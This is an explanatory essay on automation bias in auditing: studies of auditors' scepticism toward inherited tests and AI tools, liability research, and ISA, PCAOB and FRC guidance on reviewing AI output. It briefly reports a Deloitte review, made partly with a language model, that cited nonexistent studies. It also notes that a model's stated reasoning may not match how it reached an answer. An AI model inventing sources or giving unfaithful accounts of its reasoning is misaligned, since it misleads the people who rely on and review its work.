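In *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Gold and colleagues, 2026), auditors used an analytical test to assess a company's sales. Most of the data looked consistent, but one part didn't fit and suggested possible fraud. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* gives the results for the 173 participants. Of those told they had developed the test themselves, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their supervisor or the client's management. This compares with 26% of those who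 had inherited the test from someone else, and 34% of those who had inherited it with a memo on how it was developed.

The test had correctly revealed the problem, so this isn't strictly over-reliance. But an auditor who accepts mostly reassuring results makes much the same mistake as one who accepts results that wrongly show no problem. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to psychological ownership, meaning that people feel less responsible for a test they didn't create. If that is right, auditors may also feel less responsible for AI tools, since a central team usually builds them and almost all users had no part in creating them.

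The researchers describe the memo as a cheap and effective remedy, but the follow-up figures only weakly support its effectiveness. Even with the memo, about two-thirds of the auditors didn't follow up. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 58 people, so the difference between 26% and 34% could easily be due to chance, though the difference between 54% and 26% is unlikely to be.

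Frequent false alarms also make auditors less responsive. In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found less professional scepticism in response to warnings from data analytics when more of the warnings were false. Making a tool more sensitive, so that it misses fewer frauds, may therefore lead a firm's staff to investigate a smaller share of its warnings.

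In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test whether using AI for one task makes auditors think less carefully about the next. Some auditors would complete a task on loan losses themselves, while others would prompt an AI to do it. In the first experiment, junior auditors would then take a short reasoning test and answer questions about their motivation. In the second, more senior auditors would move on to a different audit task, some of them after ranking reasons to find their work rewarding. Holmstrom and Peters predict that using AI will reduce auditors' sense of choice, competence and connection to colleagues, which will lower their motivation and worsen their judgment. They expect the ranking exercise to partly offset these effects.

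Their document is a proposal and contains no results. The experiments also wouldn't test whether auditors catch an AI's errors, because the researchers plan to use a task the AI can do properly without help.

Accountants know that AI makes mistakes. In a study at the British firm Beever and Struthers, reported by The Accountant, 72% of those surveyed feared that generative AI might give incorrect output or support flawed decisions. But people who fear errors can still miss them. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* describes a Deloitte review for the Australian government that cited nonexistent studies and misquoted a judge. An expert in welfare law pointed out the errors, and the corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had produced the review partly with a language model. The review wasn't a financial audit, but it shows that false references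 can get past a Big Four firm's own checks even when they are obvious to someone who knows the subject.

### The price of checking

An auditor who investigates a suspicion and finds nothing has used up time on a tight budget. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) found that evaluators rewarded audit staff whose scepticism uncovered a misstatement but penalised staff whose equally appropriate scepticism did not. The researchers tried to remove this bias and failed.

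More accurate AI could make auditors more likely to rely on it too much. If a tool's output is wrong in two cases out of 100, a junior who checks all 100 will find no errors in 98 of them. A supervisor who judges the checks by the errors they find will see most of that time as wasted, and the junior will learn to stop checking.

The risk of lawsuits may give auditors a reason to rely less on AI. *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, a study of auditor liability, describes an experiment in which mock jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent when an AI had performed an audit procedure than when human auditors had. The difference was larger for complex tasks, and the researchers link it to jurors' lower trust in the AI approach.

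On its own, this result would make firms reluctant to use AI for difficult judgments, or lead them to repeat its work by hand. But in the radiology cases described earlier, mock jurors were harsh on doctors who missed something an AI had found, which suggests a second risk. An auditor who takes both risks seriously would follow up every warning and place little trust in an all-clear. That would reduce the most dangerous kind of over-reliance, but auditors would spend many hours on false alarms.

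This is speculation about how auditors would respond, because the experiment measured jurors' verdicts, not auditors' behaviour. The experiment also compared a procedure done by AI with one done by people, whereas in many audits an AI suggests and a person decides.

### What the rules say

ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing quality on an audit, lists automation bias among its examples of unconscious auditor biases. The international ethics code for accountants lists it too. Both texts give it as an example in their explanatory material. Auditors have to be aware of it, but neither text prescribes a particular check. *Technology Frequently Asked Questions*, from the global accountancy federation IFAC, also warns of automation bias but adds that technology can reduce other biases, such as the tendency to look for evidence that confirms what one already believes.

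The IAASB is still revising how its standards deal with technology. Its *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2025) notes that under ISA 220 (Revised), technology may strengthen scepticism by helping auditors spot unusual trends and challenge management. The April 2026 version gives high priority to the wording of the standards. One option is to replace the very broad term "automated tools and techniques".

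American rules focus on the data that go into an analysis. In 2024 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyse electronic information. One new paragraph, AS 1105.10A, covers the reliability of electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025), an American industry body. The paragraph helps when a client supplies altered bank data, but it doesn't address wrong conclusions that an AI draws from sound data. A broader PCAOB standard, QC 1000, will require firms to run a quality control system that responds to their particular risks. The regulator has postponed it to 15 December 2026.

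In a speech of 9 December 2025, *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch, the Financial Statement Auditor Is Indispensable*, the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, welcomed AI's ability to analyse every transaction but warned that growing dependence on it could erode critical thinking, scepticism and judgment, and that junior auditors would need new ways to learn. The warning is reasonable, but Botic supported it with indirect research, citing an MIT study of people who wrote essays with an AI assistant and an article about automation bias in auditing blockchain. Botic spoke as an individual board member, not for the full board, and the speech created no new duty.

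British guidance is the most detailed. The FRC's 2025 review found that the six largest firms all test whether a tool works before releasing it widely. Only two recorded the tool's limitations on their approval forms, while others explained them in training. In separate guidance, the FRC set out how auditors should document AI tools on the audit file.

In March 2026 the FRC published what it calls the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. The guidance divides the risks to audit quality into wrong output, misuse of sound output and methods that don't meet auditing standards. In its example of misuse, an AI searches contracts for leases and summarises what it finds. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the full contracts and misses an obligation that the company should have recorded. The usual definition of over-reliance doesn't cover this case, because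 the summary was correct but the auditor misunderstood its scope.

The FRC recommends catching errors through testing, training and review by people who know the subject and understand automation bias. Reviewers may need to form an independent view, for instance by reading the source of a summary or drawing up their own list of risks. But the guidance leaves the amount of review to professional judgment, and less may be enough for a tool that has tested well. It also allows a greater chance of wrong output if the new procedure still lowers the overall risk of a bad audit. This is sensible because the alternative may be to check a sample of 60 entries out of a million.

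The FRC's guidance deliberately leaves out the gradual erosion of human expertise, which the FRC classes as a risk to the organisation rather than to the quality of an individual audit. The theory of technology dominance implies that the two risks are hard to separate, because the reviews the guidance recommends depend on people who have kept that expertise.

### Would these requirements help auditors catch errors?

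Requiring auditors to be sceptical is not enough by itself. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, observe that scepticism appears throughout auditing standards, yet inspectors around the world often identify a lack of it as a root cause of deficient audits. Outside auditing, instructions to double-check did not protect the medical students from false alerts. In a flight simulation, teaching people about automation bias worked better than prompts alone, which supports the FRC's emphasis on training.

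Firms should also not mistake distrust of AI for scepticism. In experiments by Peecher and colleagues, some auditors discounted a sound objection to the client's figures because the advice relied on AI.

Documentation of how a tool was developed and tested could help if it reaches the person who uses the tool. The experiment on inherited tests offers weak support for this: a memo about the test's development seemed to increase follow-up slightly. But firms keep the records of their central testing outside individual audit files, so an auditor may never see them. A short list of the errors found in testing would probably help a user more than proof that the tool passed. Requiring auditors to write down why they accepted an AI's output might make them reconsider it, or they might copy a standard paragraph from last year's file. None of the studies described here tested such a requirement.

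The case for explanations is mixed. The FRC suggests that a tool could reduce misinterpretation by showing the chain of thought behind its output, with references to the information it used. In general research, explanations have improved decisions very little and have often made wrong advice more convincing, and a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. References are more promising because an auditor can check the output against the source, such as a contract, but they help only if auditors use them. Sutton and colleagues cite a study in which experts made no effort to look up information that would have shown them how an aid worked.

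The best-supported of the FRC's suggestions is that auditors form their own view before seeing the AI's output. This resembles cognitive forcing, which reduced over-reliance in the experiment on meal ingredients, although doctors who decided first sometimes kept their own wrong diagnosis. It also keeps auditors in practice. The drawback is that an auditor who reads all the minutes before looking at the AI's summary saves no time, so firms could reserve this approach for the riskiest areas and a random selection of the rest.

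Inspections might give firms a reason to pay for such checks, but British firms will face fewer inspections. Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026) reports that the FRC plans to rely more on firms' own quality management systems.

Firms mostly test the tool, while the guidance relies on the person who reviews its output. A researcher quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), which is about teachers who miss an AI's errors, complains that "whether human oversight actually works tends to get assumed instead of being tested". The FRC advises that firms may need stricter rules for a tool if reviewers can't reliably spot its errors, but a firm can only find this out by testing its reviewers. It already has test cases where it knows the tool was wrong. It could mix these with correct outputs, give them to audit teams without saying which are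 which, and count how many errors the teams find and how many correct outputs they reject.
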